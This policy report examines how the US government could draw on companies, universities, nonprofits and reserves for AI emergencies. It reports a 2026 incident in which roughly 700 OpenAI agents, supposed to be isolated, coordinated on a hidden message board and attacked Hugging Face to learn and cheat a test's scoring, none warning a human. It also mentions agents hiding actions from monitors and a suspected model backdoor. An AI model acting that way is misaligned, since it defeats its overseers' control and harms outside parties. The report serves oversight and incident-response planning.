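Services Australia's own record shows that a duty to report breaches does not ensure prompt reporting. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency had reported 117 of its own 165 notifiable breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them. The audit also found that the agency had no legal power to make other organisations tell it about breaches. The auditor recommended that the government consider arrangements to give the agency timely notice of breaches involving identifiers such as Medicare numbers. Those arrangements would not have covered OpenAI's break-in, which exposed no personal information as far as anyone knows.

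A reporting duty also doesn't reveal incidents that a company hasn't noticed. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only when it reviewed old records, and Anthropic began its own search after a competitor's announcement. A law could require developers to check their agents' logs regularly, but at OpenAI's reported costs, a smaller company couldn't afford a full review.

Liaisons cost less and need no new law. Each side would name people the other could reach at night, and they would agree beforehand which logs the company hands over first, who else in government hears about the incident and who announces it. The testing partnerships are a good place to start. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published by Anthropic, credits the two governments' testers with materially improving the security of Anthropic's systems, and says such partnerships work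 best when the technical teams cooperate closely. A liaison can't force a company to share bad news, but an engineer may find it easier to call someone she already knows than to write to a tip-off address.

The most far-reaching option would be to station government inspectors full-time at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does at nuclear power plants. These resident inspectors could learn a company's training history and internal tools before anything went wrong, which outsiders can't do in a crisis. They would answer to the government, unlike the third-party evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host.

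Qualified inspectors would be hard to find. Placing two at each of the five companies that work with CAISI would take ten people, about half of CAISI's staff in late 2025, and they would need to be skilled enough to notice what the company's own reviewers had missed. Inspectors who stayed for years might also adopt the company's views, and those who left might take its secrets to a rival. A company in a dispute with the administration could reasonably fear that its inspectors were also reporting on matters unrelated to safety.

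Liaisons should come first because agencies could set them up in weeks. A reporting law should follow, since a liaison depends on the company's goodwill. Inspectors make more sense once the government has enough specialists to spare. The government would still need to borrow people under any of these arrangements, because logs are of little use to an agency with nobody who can interpret them.

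## Universities

Universities have experts who understand AI failures in depth and mostly own no shares in the company whose model has failed. But they are scattered across many departments, few have worked in an emergency, and they depend on companies for access to the newest models. The supply of these experts is also less secure than it was, because the federal government has been making far fewer research grants.

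### What academics know

O'Brien and colleagues find that universities are strongest in work that needs deep theoretical knowledge. Several of the fields they list would help in the search for the suspected backdoor in the power-grid scenario.

- **Adversarial machine learning** is the study of how attackers fool or corrupt models, and how to stop them. Someone who plants backdoors in test models for research would have a good idea of where to look for a real one.
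- **Interpretability** researchers examine a model's internal workings, and could look there for the backdoor's trigger.
- **Formal verification** uses mathematical proof to show that a system will always stay within set limits. Proving much about a whole frontier model would be very hard, but engineers might be able to prove that a manual override works whatever the model does.

Universities also have biologists and cybersecurity researchers on the same campus as their AI specialists. Two colleagues from different fields who have already worked together share a technical language, so they could be nearly as useful as one of the rare experts in both.

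O'Brien and colleagues name the computer science departments at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. Most people in a large department work on other subjects, so an official would need a more specific group. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, has about 18 technical staff, nearly as many people as CAISI had in total in late 2025.

### Shares, second jobs and company grants

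Doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate) know the technical details well and usually don't have company shares, so they avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. But many will soon work for a company, and Section 208 also applies to people negotiating for a job. A student about to finish may be interviewing with the developer whose model has failed, or with its closest rival.

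Professors have had longer to form ties with industry. A professor who works part-time for a frontier developer would need a waiver to investigate its model, just as a full-time engineer there would. If a professor has founded a security start-up, her shares could disqualify her from working on an incident that might bring the company customers.

Company funding for a laboratory is harder to judge. A developer might pay for three of the professor's doctoral students. The university's financial interests count because it employs her, but an ethics lawyer might decide that her findings were too loosely connected to the grant to disqualify her. She would still know that her students' pay depended on the company's goodwill. Agencies should ask academics who funds their laboratory as well as what they own, and ask students where they have applied for jobs.

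An academic with none of these ties is a better choice than a developer's engineer for checking a company's claim that its model is safe.

### Freedom to publish

Academics can usually publish their work without a company's permission. This freedom mostly helps governments before an emergency, when their staff have time to learn the methods. It is becoming more valuable as companies grow more secretive.

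An academic who joins a response gives up much of this freedom. She can't write freely about a developer's confidential weights or classified intelligence on an attacker. A university that reads the post-service rules as strictly as MIT does could also stop a professor from studying the failure she helped repair. Going a few months without a paper is probably manageable for a tenured professor but may not be for a postdoc looking for a permanent job.

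### Calling up a professor for 130 days

Schedule A's provision for professors allows at most 130 working days a year. eCFR's *Excepted Service*, the current text of the regulation, limits the provision to people who genuinely teach or research on the faculty of an accredited institution. The post must be scientific, professional or analytical, and the professor must be specially qualified to fill it.

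A call-up would go roughly like this:

1. The agency describes the post and confirms that the professor is on the faculty and qualified for it.
2. It designates her a special government employee, so that she can keep her university salary as well as her government pay.
3. Ethics lawyers check her outside work, investments and funding while investigators begin her vetting.
4. She arranges leave and hands over her teaching.
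5. She works full-time, or comes in when the agency calls.

The agency doesn't need an agreement with the university, though it would for an IPA loan. The researcher will still want the university's permission if she hopes to return to her job.

An academic could earn about $81,000 from the government in 130 days, on top of her salary if the university kept paying it. O'Brien and colleagues think the extra income could attract academics but would make little difference to the best-paid company researchers.

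The route also suits people on standby. Temporary appointments normally end within two years, but that limit doesn't apply to intermittent work of less than 1,040 hours a year, excluding overtime. Working 130 eight-hour days comes to exactly 1,040 hours, so a professor who wanted to stay on call for more than two years would have to work slightly less than that each year. Initial training of up to 120 days doesn't count towards the 1,040 hours, but the eCFR includes no similar exception to the 130-day limit. The agency also can't use the 60-day critical-need route to keep her once her 130 days are used up.

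The route's biggest drawback is that it covers only faculty. Doctoral students don't qualify, and many postdocs probably don't either, although they are the academics least likely to own shares. Another part of Schedule A covers research associates with doctorates, but only if the National Research Council refers them through its postdoctoral programme, so it would help little in a sudden emergency. For most students and postdocs, the agency would have to use the critical-need route or an IPA loan.

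### What the university loses

Professors can work for the government during academic breaks, but an emergency may not coincide with one. If they are free for three months each summer, an emergency that is equally likely to start at any time of year has about a one-in-four chance of starting then. One that started in August would probably continue into the new term.

A professor called up on 1 October for 60 working days would be away until late December and miss most of the autumn term. A colleague would have to take over her course, and her doctoral students would lose their supervisor for three months. She might also miss the deadline for the grant that pays the students.

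Small laboratories can depend heavily on one or two people below the professor. *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a researcher who let go a senior postdoc and a full-time staff member after two expected grants failed to arrive. The researcher could no longer supervise the usual 10 to 12 undergraduate assistants, and several studies stopped. Lending the government a postdoc for a few months could have a similar effect, although the postdoc would come back.

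Academics can struggle to get leave even when they give notice. O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that a university would let a large share of its AI faculty take leave at the same time. An agency that needed 40 academics would probably do better to ask for two from each of 20 universities than ten from each of four. That would spread the disruption, but the agency would have to deal with 20 employers. Offering to pay for replacement teachers might persuade some universities to agree.

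### Finding people and preparing them

Because academics are scattered, the government would need to identify the ones it wanted before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues suggest looking for people at annual conferences such as NeurIPS and through university fellowships such as the one at Princeton's AI laboratory. Any list would need frequent updates, since doctoral students graduate and postdocs leave when their contracts end. Professors stay longer and would usually know where their former students had gone.

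Academics also have little practice at working under pressure. A researcher who finds an odd result can spend months working out what it means, while a task force may need her best guess by the evening. Joint exercises would help, as would pairing academics with engineers from a federally funded research centre, who are more used to working with government agencies.

### Access to models and computing power

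How much an academic can do on the first day depends largely on whether the model's weights are public. If hackers have published a stolen model's weights, a university team with enough computing power can start studying it without the developer's help. If the model is closed, the team needs permission from the developer or help from an agency that already has access. Computing power is a problem in both cases, because private owners hold nearly all of it.

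Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, proposed a research consortium, run by DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), to deal with both shortages. AI companies would give researchers computing credits and access to their models. In return, the companies would get government-funded researchers working on their problems, early access to the results and shared intellectual property rights.

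The memo also proposed a fellowship for doctoral students and postdocs in AI security, with computing resources and work placements at government laboratories. The fellowship and a programme of small, fast grants would together cost about $40 million a year, though a pilot could start with $5 million to $10 million. Former fellows would be useful in an emergency because they would already be familiar with both the subject and a government agency.

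However, the consortium would make academics more dependent on the companies. A researcher whose next project needed a developer's model might hesitate to criticise that developer. The government could reduce this risk by paying for the computing power itself and making it hard for a company to withdraw an individual researcher's access.

### Fewer federal grants

The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* describes the foundation as a major source of federal money for university research, especially in fields such as computer science. In 2025 President Trump proposed cutting its budget from $8.8 billion to $3.9 billion, Inside Higher Ed reported. Congress instead gave it $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, but the money has been slow to reach researchers.

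The September figures below come from Quinn's *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (2026), and the others come from Agarwal.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All new grants by 5 July | 2,179 | 5,865 (average for 2021–24) |
| New grants from the computing directorate by 5 July | 474 | 838 (average for 2021–24) |
| All new grants by mid-September | 6,200 | 8,600 (2025) |
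| Money committed by mid-September | $6.3 billion | $8.1 billion (2025) |
| New graduate fellowships | 2,599 | 1,500 (2025) |

By July, computing grants were down 43% from their earlier average, compared with 63% for all grants. Computing grants have therefore fallen less than those in most subjects, but the directorate funds many fields besides AI security, so these figures don't show how that field has fared. Agarwal works for an association of research universities, which has an interest in higher funding, but the grant counts come from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants.

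The drop in the number of new grants also makes the loss of money look larger than it is. *US NSF Issues Fewest New Grants in 40 Years* (Wen Lele, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Nature*, explains that NSF now pays most grants in full at the start instead of in yearly instalments. The same budget therefore pays for fewer new grants. NSF told reporters that it was concentrating on larger and longer grants.

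Reports differ on where the rest of the money is going. Wen reports that NSF moved $1 billion into a central account, mostly for a programme on major research challenges in fields including AI. Mervis, in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, cites unnamed sources who suspect that NSF cut hundreds of basic science programmes to fund X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative to turn discoveries into products. Eos (2026) reports that the 2026 budget included no money for X-Labs. If either Wen or Mervis's sources are right, some of the money could return to AI researchers, though perhaps not to those who study security.

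In its budget request for 2026, the White House promised to keep AI funding at current levels, Michigan Public (2025) reported. But AI researchers also work in departments that depend on other grants. Some universities told Agarwal's association they had reduced graduate enrolment or cut staff, and one said it had lost outstanding faculty to industry and European institutions.

For emergency planning, the movement of academics to industry may matter more than the number of grants. A professor who joins a frontier developer still lives in the country and may learn more about the newest models, but she will probably hold shares in the company and work for an employer with an interest in the outcome. The cuts could therefore reduce the number of independent experts even if the total number stayed the same.

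New funding will take time to help. NSF has opened 12 funding calls worth more than $1.5 billion for foundational research, but one university told the association that its successful proposals now wait an average of 395 days. In July 2026, NSF announced the first awards under its CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service programme, which pays for colleges to train students in both AI and cybersecurity, including incident response and digital forensics. Government agencies are particularly short of people with both skills. However, students starting now will need several years of training and experience before they could lead the search for a backdoor.

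## Nonprofit research organisations and independent researchers

A few nonprofits have done something close to emergency work on a frontier model. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research sent three people into OpenAI's offices to find out why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. These groups have no models of their own to protect, which makes them useful to a government that doesn't want to rely on a developer's own account. But they have few people, and they usually see only what a developer agrees to show them.

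### METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what frontier models can do and whether developers' safeguards would catch a misbehaving model. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in 2023. Redwood Research and FAR.AI study alignment and control. Control means designing safeguards that work even if the model tries to get round them.

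Control research suits the power-grid scenario, where operators have to choose between running a system they distrust and switching it off. A control specialist might offer a middle option, such as letting the system keep watching for attacks while a person or a second model approves each action it takes.

O'Brien and colleagues add that these groups often study subjects that companies neglect. One is unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. If someone had jailbroken a commercial chatbot to design a pathogen, unlearning might be a more lasting repair than another filter. It would not affect copies of a stolen model already circulating.

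The 2025 census of safety organisations counted 30 technical staff at METR, more people than CAISI had in total. METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which is about seven times CAISI's annual budget. At the $350,000 a year that IFP assumes for a technical employee at CAISI, that would pay for about 200 person-years of work. METR's costs may differ, and donors may spread the money over several years, but a shortage of skilled people probably limits METR more than a shortage of funds does.

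Because nonprofit staff expect lower pay than company staff on average, a few months on a federal salary should cost them less.

### How METR and Redwood came to investigate OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. On 28 July METR published a proposal for handling such cases. Companies would keep systematic records of incidents, and outside researchers would investigate the worst ones or at least review the company's own investigation, The Decoder reported.

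OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry the next day, and the three investigators started that evening. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, worked under a contract with METR.

That is far faster than the government could have managed, since preliminary vetting alone takes an average of 24 days in the Top Secret tier. It helped that the organisations had already worked together. METR had tested one of OpenAI's models in June, and METR and Redwood had begun a separate exercise at OpenAI eight days earlier.

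### Three visits to OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how the investigators' evidence changed from one visit to the next. The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. Most of their evidence came from transcripts of what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote along the way. The rest came from an improvised message board the agents had used to communicate.

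| Visit | Main records | State of the inquiry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then 200 more and 1.2 million message-board entries | A draft by 1 August, with no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study them | Evidence that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |

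OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. To find out what was missing, the investigators tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the early transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. With the full set of transcripts, the investigators could link 99 messages out of 100 to an agent.

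Any government that receives logs from a developer could use the same check, even if it doesn't suspect the company of hiding anything. OpenAI handed over more data when the investigators showed that the first set was incomplete, and nine of its researchers answered their questions in some depth.

The inquiry concluded that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked so they could cheat it. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The investigators found no agent that tried to warn a human.

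### What the investigators could not check

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The seventh question was sensible, although a "yes" would also have moved some of the blame away from the model.

Other subjects were out of scope:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
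- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the agents had compromised computer systems
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate

A government would want answers to most of these questions in an emergency. The inquiry therefore shows that outsiders can quickly reconstruct what happened, but it does not show that they could have told officials whether it was safe to switch the model back on.

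The investigators also couldn't run experiments on the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data.

The amount of reading was also a problem. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had less than seven minutes for each of the 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). They delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers.

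METR says these AI analysts made mistakes that its team sometimes took a while to notice, and that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The team didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but couldn't rule it out. METR also thinks it couldn't have completed the inquiry in the time available without AI help, which seems right.

Government investigators would have the same difficulty with any large incident. They could at least repeat part of the analysis with another company's model. A developer would probably object to sending its logs to a rival, but it might let investigators run a model with public weights on its own computers.

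### OpenAI's control over the report

The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

METR had one useful protection, a statement at the top of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. This lets readers know what the investigators thought of the cuts, even though they can't see the missing material.

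OpenAI gave four rounds of feedback between 2 and 24 August, some of it on emphasis and tone. The report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account, which the investigators had not seen in advance.

METR's investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in next time, and they say in a footnote that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. But even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be gentle with a company if it needs to be invited back.

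Some critics want investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. That would remove much of the pressure, but it would need a law. METR replies that early voluntary access is valuable and that OpenAI was very forthcoming. Both points seem fair, but a government shouldn't expect a company to be as forthcoming when it disagrees with the investigators or expects a prosecution.

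### Money, staff and donors

Money from developers looks like a fairly small problem at METR. It took no payment from OpenAI for the inquiry, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth around $400,000. That is about 0.6% of the $71 million METR had recently raised, and the investigators used all of it on the inquiry. Conflict-of-interest lawyers would probably find it much easier to clear a METR employee than an engineer with shares in a developer.

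The movement of people between developers and evaluators is harder to deal with. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, that a credible government evaluator has to hire from frontier developers because hardly anyone else has the expertise. She recommends recusal rules, barriers around sensitive information and cooling-off periods. The same reasoning applies to nonprofits, but an organisation with only a few dozen specialists has few people to replace anyone who is recused. An agency that borrows someone from a nonprofit should ask which developers that person has worked for and whether they are applying to any.

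Two evaluators may also be less independent of each other than they look. METR and Redwood did the Hugging Face inquiry together, so neither would be a good choice to check it. METR also received support in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. If another evaluator relied on the same donors, both might concentrate on the risks those donors worried about most, so it is worth checking who funds each evaluator, as with RAND.

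Evaluators are also becoming attractive targets for spies, because one organisation may know the weaknesses of several developers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want this access. Outsiders used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which involved a model OpenAI had not yet released.

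METR has had a team at Anthropic since October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The update says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind.

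The terms vary a lot. The table includes two earlier exercises in which evaluators attacked a developer's systems for monitoring its own agents.

| Exercise | People | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, reported in March | One for three weeks | Some of the monitoring and security systems | Full report to Anthropic, a redacted copy to some METR staff and a public summary |
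| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One from each | Internal code, documents and some staff | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions |
| Hugging Face inquiry, 29 July to 16 August | Three for six days | Transcripts, message-board records and interviews | Public report; OpenAI could redact it, and METR could say whether the cuts mattered |
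| METR at Anthropic, from October | Reportedly six | Similar to an employee's | METR publishes its risk assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

These exercises have found real faults. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two evaluators at OpenAI found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

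In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the November agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise because each evaluator gets access only for a particular assessment. Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

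That last right improves on the summer's monitoring exercise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it "meta-transparency": the evaluators can publicly explain the limits of their work. But OpenAI may be tempted to use its redaction rights heavily, because California sued it in the same week. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

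Embedded evaluators could be some of the most useful people to call in an emergency. After a few months inside a company, they would know where its logs are and which safeguards it runs, without being its employees. But they may not be free to tell the government what they know. The evaluators at OpenAI in the summer used computers that never left the building. After the exercise at Anthropic, METR shared only a redacted report internally, and only with some of its staff (METR, 2026).

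Agencies should therefore ask developers to agree in advance that outside evaluators embedded with them may brief named officials in an emergency. Without such an agreement, an official might bring in the one outsider who understood a failed model and find that she wasn't allowed to discuss it.

### Lending five people

METR published at least nine reviews, tests or investigations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and safeguards between March and early November 2026. Its president also testified to the Senate. More such work is coming, because the companies that signed the White House accord on super intelligence in September promised to use independent auditors or evaluators. The federal law that OpenAI proposed in June would also require large developers to commission an audit every year. Khan doubts that there are enough qualified auditors.

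If the government asked METR for five people, that would be 17% of the 30 technical staff in the 2025 census. But six people are reportedly at Anthropic, and if the two assessments at OpenAI took three people each, only 18 would be free. Lending five would take 28% of those 18 and leave 13 for all other work. METR has probably grown since the census. With 60 technical staff and the same commitments, it would be lending about a tenth of those available.

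The effect on a single project could be much worse. Apollo Research's team at OpenAI has six people for four months, or 24 person-months of work. Lending five of them for two months would remove 10 person-months, about 42% of the total, and leave one person on the project during that time. A frontier developer with 300 safety researchers could lend five and lose less than 2% of them.

The teams are thinly staffed even without an emergency. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team that small to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's internal documents. Krell still prefers the arrangement to having no evaluators at the company, and others quoted in the article were more enthusiastic.

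Khan suggests the government could carry out the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. This could be faster than building a private auditing industry, and the auditor wouldn't depend on fees from the company it audits. But the government would have to recruit many of the same specialists, which would mostly shift the shortage elsewhere.

In an emergency, an agency could limit the damage by asking several groups for one or two people each. Evaluators already inside the company whose model has failed should usually stay there, because they can do more with the logs and engineers nearby than in a government office. The agency should instead borrow people working on less urgent research or at a developer that isn't involved.

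Those who work for nonprofits can come on IPA loans, if the agency starts arranging them months ahead.

### Commercial evaluators

An agency that needs more capacity can contract a large consulting or cybersecurity firm, which can deploy far more people than METR can. OpenAI used both a company and nonprofits after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings and advise on preventing future incidents, while METR and Redwood studied the model's behaviour.

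Governments could sensibly copy this division of labour. Security firms have long experience of tracing intruders through computer systems, but working out why an AI model broke into a system is a newer skill, and even a large firm may have nobody who can do it.

The usual objection to commercial evaluators is that the company under examination chooses and pays them. Khan mentions independent selection and regular rotation as standard remedies. In an emergency the government would be the client, which removes the most direct problem, but a firm might still avoid offending a developer it hoped to keep as a customer.

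Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, shows how close an evaluator and a developer can become. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Its skill at examining the inside of a model could be very valuable to an agency searching for a backdoor, but the agency should prefer someone else to judge whether OpenAI's model was safe.

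Outside testing can also cause an emergency. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in a test environment that another organisation ran. Before an agency lets any outside group, whether a nonprofit or a company, test a dangerous model, its own engineers should check that the test environment is cut off from the internet.

### Independent researchers

Some good AI security researchers have no regular employer and may work with several institutions at once. O'Brien and colleagues warn that government hiring filters, which tend to select for advanced degrees or long CVs, could reject such researchers. They expect independent researchers to be the right choice only occasionally, when an emergency requires a rare speciality.

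The filters are partly the agency's choice. Under the critical-need route, the agency sets a job's required qualifications, so it could ask for a record of finding hidden behaviours in models instead of a degree. An expert appointment could also work, but an IPA loan could not.

Multiple affiliations slow the ethics review. A researcher might have a grant from one nonprofit, a part-time contract with another and occasional paid work for a developer, and lawyers would have to consider each. Culture may also be an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that many of these people are used to flexible, fast-moving work, which government seldom offers.

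An agency could avoid some of this by having a nonprofit hire researchers under contract, in the way METR hired Greenblatt for the Hugging Face inquiry. The nonprofit would already know whose work was good, which federal hiring managers often can't judge.

An agency that prefers to hire directly can test candidates. It could give a candidate a small model with a planted backdoor and a day to look for it, then have one of its engineers ask her how she searched. That would predict her usefulness in the power-grid scenario better than whether she had finished a doctorate.

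## Reserves and retainers arranged before an emergency

Before an emergency starts, an agency can do most of the slow work of borrowing an expert. It can clear the person, settle the ethics questions and agree terms with the employer. A reserve makes these arrangements for individuals, while an advance contract or a retainer mostly makes them through the organisations that supply the experts. President Trump ordered the creation of an AI reserve in June 2026, but his administration was still drafting the reserve's recruitment page in December.

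### How a National AI Reserve Corps would work

O'Brien and colleagues make six recommendations, and a National AI Reserve Corps is the only one they think might be enough by itself. It would work roughly like this:

1. A dedicated office in one agency recruits people for particular skills from companies, universities, FFRDCs and nonprofits, along with independent researchers.
2. The office gets them security clearances while they carry on with their normal jobs.
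3. They train regularly with one another and with the agencies they might join.
4. When an emergency begins, the office calls up the members whose skills fit and appoints them as special government employees.
5. They receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.
6. As the emergency changes, the office releases some members and calls up others.

The joint exercises are the biggest advantage over contracts, which make such exercises harder to organise. A single office could also stop agencies from competing for the same few specialists, and it could recruit for new skills as the technology changes.

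Job protection is harder to arrange than pay, because special government employees can keep their outside salaries. Military reservists have a legal right to return to their civilian jobs, but an agency can't on its own require private employers to give its reservists the same right, so Congress would probably have to pass a law.

Exercises also count toward the 130 days a year that a special government employee is expected to work, so ten days of training would leave 120 for an emergency.

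### Which agency should run it

O'Brien and colleagues suggest four possible hosts and leave the choice to the government. The drawbacks listed here for Homeland Security and NIST reflect what has happened to their staff since 2025.

| Host | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Prestige that could attract top experts; it has housed technology teams before, such as the US Digital Service | Little capacity to hire people or run operations; a new president could drop the programme |
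| Energy Department | Many scientists; long experience of working with universities and industry; a role in protecting the power grid | Responding to emergencies is not its main job |
| Homeland Security | Legal powers over emergency preparedness, infrastructure and cybersecurity; an existing Surge Capacity Force for disasters | CISA lost about a third of its staff in a year, and the department's AI Corps also lost people |
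| NIST | CAISI's testing agreements with developers, and staff who can judge candidates' skills | CAISI is tiny, has no emergency powers and has had a turbulent year |

Homeland Security is in principle the best agency to host the reserve because emergencies are a large part of its work. But it would have to run the reserve while rebuilding its own staff. The Energy Department may be the safer choice for now, since its laboratories have classified facilities where members could train. CAISI should help choose the members, whichever agency is the host.

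### The reserve ordered in June 2026

According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the president gave the job to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which is not one of the four. His June memorandum on AI and national security calls for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of "top non-governmental experts", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

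OPM knows the hiring rules best, but it doesn't run emergency responses, so another agency would have to direct the members once they arrived. The memorandum also left out how to create the reserve, according to a law firm's alert republished by Mondaq.

More details emerged on 1 December, when OPM briefly published a draft recruitment site, scout.gov, which it told reporters staff had done in error. According to *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*, members would keep their day jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. They would be US citizens with security clearances, would probably become special government employees, and would never advise on matters involving their own employers. These details need confirming because the article retells a *Washington Sun* story based on screenshots, and its author may have used AI to prepare it.

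If they are right, the plan has two weaknesses:

- A reserve that served only the Defense Department would suit just two of the seven emergencies in the surge report. Nobody in it would be on call for the power-grid backdoor or the engineered pathogen, unless the department agreed to lend its advisers.
- The clearance requirement could exclude most of the people the reserve needs. If applicants must already have a clearance, few researchers at frontier developers will qualify. If OPM will sponsor them, the reserve would remove the longest delay in an emergency.

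The reserve may also not last. In *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*, published soon after the memorandum, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the reserve has neither its own funding from Congress nor a basis in law, so the next president could end it. The group wants Congress to write a reserve of cleared experts into the annual defence authorisation act. That would take longer than a presidential order, but employers might be more willing to sign agreements with a programme that would still exist in three years.

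### The earlier reserve that stalled

In *China's Sputnik moment*, an opinion piece from July, Siskind (2026) asked whether Trump's reserve would succeed where the last one had stalled. It is not certain which earlier reserve Siskind meant, or why it stalled.

The closest known predecessor is the National Reserve Digital Corps, which the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body set up by Congress, proposed as a civilian version of the military reserve. Members would have been special government employees who worked at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers.

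That commitment is a poor model for an emergency reserve. Members who had already worked their 38 days would have only 92 left for a crisis, and 38 days a year is a lot to ask of someone at a frontier developer. The commission wanted its corps to give agencies regular part-time help rather than emergency support. If that corps was the one that stalled, its failure is weak evidence of whether experts would answer an emergency call.

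### The US Tech Force

The Tech Force comes closest to a working reserve, although it fills full-time jobs. OPM launched it in December 2025 to bring 1,000 technologists into agencies for one or two years, with teams of about 30 to 40 at most large agencies. It attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute.

Filling the jobs took much longer. When the programme was new, Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government* reported that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, expected to start making offers within 30 to 45 days. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* reports that OPM began suggesting candidates to agencies around April and had hired roughly 200 people by May, of whom 10 had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and about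 500 in mid-November, half the target for the first cohort. OPM says it will reach the target.

Officials blame familiar hiring problems. The Energy Department's chief information officer said in June that onboarding took a long time even when the Tech Force had found the candidates. Another official wrote in a post that federal law's preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. He was temporarily placed on leave afterward.

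In May, 200 people had been hired but only 10 were at work. A reserve could similarly have 200 names on its list but very few people ready to start. It should count a member as ready only when that person has a clearance, a building pass, a working computer account and an agreement with their employer.

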